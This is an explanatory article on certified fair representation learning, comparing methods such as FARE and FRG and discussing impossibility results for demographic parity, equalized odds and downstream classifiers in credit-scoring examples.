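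| Condition group | Measured gap at most 0.20: accuracy / limit | Measured gap at most 0.05: accuracy / limit |
|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 79.3% / 0.73 | 78.7% / 0.57 |
| NEUMENT | 73.2% / 0.72 | 72.1% / 0.43 |
| ARTHSPIN | 74.4% / 0.55 | 69.5% / 0.12 |
| METAB3 | 69.8% / 0.48 | 66.1% / 0.12 |
| MSC2A3 | 67.4% / 0.48 | 63.0% / 0.12 |

For MISCHRT, a classifier with a gap of at most 0.05 between age groups used a representation whose certificate limits the gap only to 0.57. An honest data consumer would treat the age groups almost equally, but the certificate does not rule out severe discrimination by a hostile one. Limits of 0.12 are possible, but they reduce accuracy by about four or five points for the last three condition groups.

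Each certificate holds for an encoder that the producer chose without looking at the validation and test records. Trying many encoders and publishing the lowest limit breaks the guarantee, as it does for classifiers tested on a held-out sample. A producer who certifies 100 encoders on the same records can restore the guarantee by dividing the permitted error probability by 100, but this loosens every limit.

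### FRG: choosing the limit in advance

With FARE, a producer who needs a limit of 0.10 has to try settings until one gives a certificate that low. FRG lets the user set both the limit ε and the acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. It is a Seldonian algorithm, so it may return no solution. Luo, Wang and colleagues published it at NeurIPS 2025 in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*.

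FRG uses a neural encoder, whose representations can vary continuously, and works in three steps:

1. Candidate selection uses 90% of the training data to find an encoder that preserves as much of each record as possible and seems likely to pass the final test. An adversary keeps trying to guess the group while the encoder trains.
2. A separate adversary then learns to guess the group from the finished encoder's representations, using the same 90%.
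3. The fairness test runs this adversary on the remaining 10% and calculates an upper confidence bound on the gap in its output. FRG returns the encoder only if the bound is at most ε.

The adversary's task follows from a theorem in the paper. For two groups and a yes-or-no output, the demographic parity gap equals the absolute covariance between the output and group membership, divided by the variance of group membership. In the three-cell example with equally large groups, approving only cell 3 gives a covariance of 0.05 and a variance of 0.25, so the gap is 0.2. Since the variance is the same for every output, the output with the largest absolute covariance is the most unfair.

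Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult and Health with sex as the protected attribute, and on Californian census data with five categories of marital status. They allowed a failure probability of 10% and trained each method on 20 random training sets. On Adult, they set unfairness limits from 0.04 to 0.16. With FRG, unfairness stayed within the limit in at least 90% of trials, even when the downstream classifier was trained to predict the protected attribute. FRG also returned an encoder at least 90% of the time.

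Most of the six competing methods exceeded the limit too often on at least some datasets, especially when the limit was strict. FARE did not, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the user's limit. Classifiers trained on FRG's representations also tended to predict better than those trained on FARE's, particularly under strict limits.

Twenty trials are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%. Even if a method never failed in 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The tight limits also depend on Student's t-test, which is only approximately valid. In the Adult experiment, the held-out 10% contained roughly 800 women. If FRG paired each woman with a man and applied Hoeffding's inequality to the differences, the margin would be about 0.086, so no encoder could pass with a limit of 0.04 or 0.08. Luo and colleagues tried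 Hoeffding's inequality and found it too conservative to be practical.

### What a trained adversary can miss

The proof of FRG's guarantee assumes that the adversary is the best possible guesser. In practice, the adversary is a network that FRG trains in the usual way, and there is no proof that it is the best possible.

Suppose that the sixth decimal place of one coordinate is even for every woman and odd for every man. A small network would probably miss this pattern and predict sex no better than chance, so the encoder would pass. But a bank that knew the pattern could accept all the men and refuse all the women. A larger held-out sample would only measure the weak adversary's performance more precisely. FRG's encoder is not designed to hide information, but its training rewards representations that defeat an adversary. Jovanović and colleagues cite several studies in which methods trained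 against an adversary overestimated how fair their representations were.

FARE does not need the assumption, because the best guess in each cell is the group that is relatively more common there. The two methods' limits are therefore not compared on equal terms. FARE's limits are higher partly because its encoder is more restricted, and partly because its proof covers every possible classifier and holds for a finite sample.

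Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give another reason to prefer finitely many cells. They prove that satisfying a finite list of fairness criteria can never certify fairness in general. If the groups' data differ in any way, some criterion outside the list detects the difference. A finite list is enough, however, when a representation can take only k values, because the groups' shares in the k cells, which FARE estimates, then determine the result of every possible test.

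### Consumers who add their own data

The bound applies only to classifiers that use the released representation and nothing else. A bank that already knows its applicants' sex can ignore the representation and discriminate directly. Less obviously, two harmless datasets can become harmful when a bank combines them. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, construct an example with two yes-or-no features:

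| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the women | 1 | 1 |
| The other half of the women | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the men | 1 | 0 |
| The other half of the men | 0 | 1 |

Each feature is 1 for exactly half of each group, so any classifier that uses only one of them has no gap. The two features together reveal everyone's sex, because their values match for women and differ for men. If two producers each released one of the features with a perfect certificate, a bank that bought both could build a classifier with a gap of 1.

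No certificate for a single release can rule this out. That would require the producer to know what other data the consumer has, or a regulator to check which data went into each classifier.

### Changes in the population

Lechner and colleagues also prove that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. If a classifier does not give everyone the same decision, some people in one group must get one decision while some people in the other group get the opposite one. In a population made up only of these people, the demographic parity gap is 1.

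Real changes are less extreme but still matter. Suppose the women in the three-cell example shift to 60%, 30% and 10% and the men to 20%, 30% and 50%. With the same encoder, the worst gap rises from 0.2 to 0.4. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015 and evaluated it on data from 2016, the results got somewhat worse.

Lechner and colleagues give a misleading example in which a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from another uses a representation designed with 10,000 people from the first group and 20,000 from the second. The change in group proportions alone doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because demographic parity compares rates within the groups. The guarantee fails when the applicants within a group differ from the people used to design the representation, such as when one group's applicants include more high earners.

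Their theorem does not contradict FARE. They accept that demographic parity is achievable when the designer has access to the population on which fairness will be measured, and FARE assumes that its sample comes from that population. A credit bureau could meet this assumption by calculating a new certificate for each bank from a sample of that bank's applicants. The limit would change, but the encoder could stay the same.

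### Measures that depend on the true outcome

FARE can certify a representation before anyone has chosen a task because demographic parity does not depend on true outcomes. Equalized odds does depend on them, and Lechner and colleagues prove that, even for a fixed population, a representation generally cannot guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and also allow perfect predictions for both. The exception is when both groups have the same rate of good outcomes in each task.

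For example, suppose 50% of women and 75% of men would repay a loan. In both groups, 80% of those who would repay also pay their rent on time, and so do 20% of those who would not. A classifier that perfectly predicts on-time rent payment then satisfies equalized odds for loans. But a classifier that perfectly predicts loan repayment does not satisfy equalized odds for rent, because it accepts 80% of the women who pay their rent on time and 92% of the men who do. A representation that allows both perfect classifiers therefore cannot guarantee equalized odds for rent.

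(The theorem overlooks one case. If one task's labels are the exact opposite of the other's, a representation that reveals only the label meets all the conditions, whatever the groups' rates.)

The result concerns perfect prediction and exact fairness, so it does not rule out approximate guarantees. FARE can also certify equal opportunity or equalized odds for one task by running the same procedure separately on people with each true outcome. The producer needs the labels for that task, and the certificate does not cover other tasks. On the Health dataset, the bounds for equalized odds became much looser as accuracy rose.

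Equal predictive value is even harder to guarantee. A data consumer can always approve everyone, and then the share of accepted applicants who repay in each group equals that group's repayment rate. No representation can prevent this, so a guarantee for every classifier is possible only if both groups repay at the same rate.

Smola and Smola study what happens when a representation has to hide the group both overall and among people with the same outcome. If the groups' repayment rates differ, such a representation cannot help to predict repayment at all. In the loan example, suppose a feature is present in 80% of people who would repay, whether they are women or men, and in a share x of those who would not. It is equally common in the two groups overall only if

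0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5x = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25x, which gives x = 0.8.

The feature is then equally common among people who would and would not repay, so it does not help predict repayment. Smola and Smola show that approximately fair features can keep some predictive value, although larger differences between the groups' rates worsen the trade-off. In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) likewise find that a representation can satisfy several group measures exactly only when the groups' rates are equal, but can satisfy them approximately when the rates differ.

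Demographic parity limits accuracy, though it does not by itself make prediction impossible. A perfect loan classifier in this example would accept 50% of women and 75% of men, a gap of 0.25. If a certificate guarantees that no classifier the bank trains has a gap above 0.10, then the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 0.15 for every such classifier.

### Guarantees for some downstream classifiers

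A producer who knows the task and trusts the consumers may not need to protect against every classifier. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* that hiding the group from all classifiers removes more information than necessary. Their method trains a model for one task on the altered data and penalizes the relationship between that model's predictions and the protected attribute. The altered data may still reveal the group.

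The producer then releases the altered data, and banks train their own models on them. A theorem gives a lower bound on how much fairer a bank's model becomes, measured by the largest possible correlation between any function of its predictions and any function of the protected attribute. The bound starts from the improvement in the producer's own model and subtracts several terms, one of which is

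√(2 − 2ρ),

where ρ is the corresponding correlation between the two models' predictions.

This term is large even when the models mostly agree, reaching 0.45 at ρ = 0.9. If the original predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the protected attribute, the improvement could be at most 0.25, so the theorem would guarantee nothing unless ρ exceeded about 0.97. The other terms raise this threshold further.

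The theorem also requires the producer's class of models to include the bank's. A producer that uses large neural networks can approximately meet this requirement for many smooth models, but the theorem also limits how sharply predictions may change between similar inputs, which decision trees may violate. The bank can calculate new features from the released data, as long as the resulting model still belongs to the producer's class, but it cannot add data from elsewhere. It must also train its model to be accurate, because the guarantee does not cover a model trained to discriminate.

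Sohn and colleagues tested their method on Adult and two census datasets with five types of downstream model. It generally balanced accuracy and fairness slightly better than four other pre-processing methods. Both measures tended to vary less between the downstream models when the researchers left out gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees.

*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the downstream classifiers. It trains an encoder and a classifier together and penalizes any statistical dependence between the representation and the protected attribute. If the dependence were zero, no classifier could recover the group from the representation. Some dependence usually remains after training, so the bound covers only replacement classifiers of limited complexity. A bank that wanted to exploit the remaining dependence could choose a more complex one.
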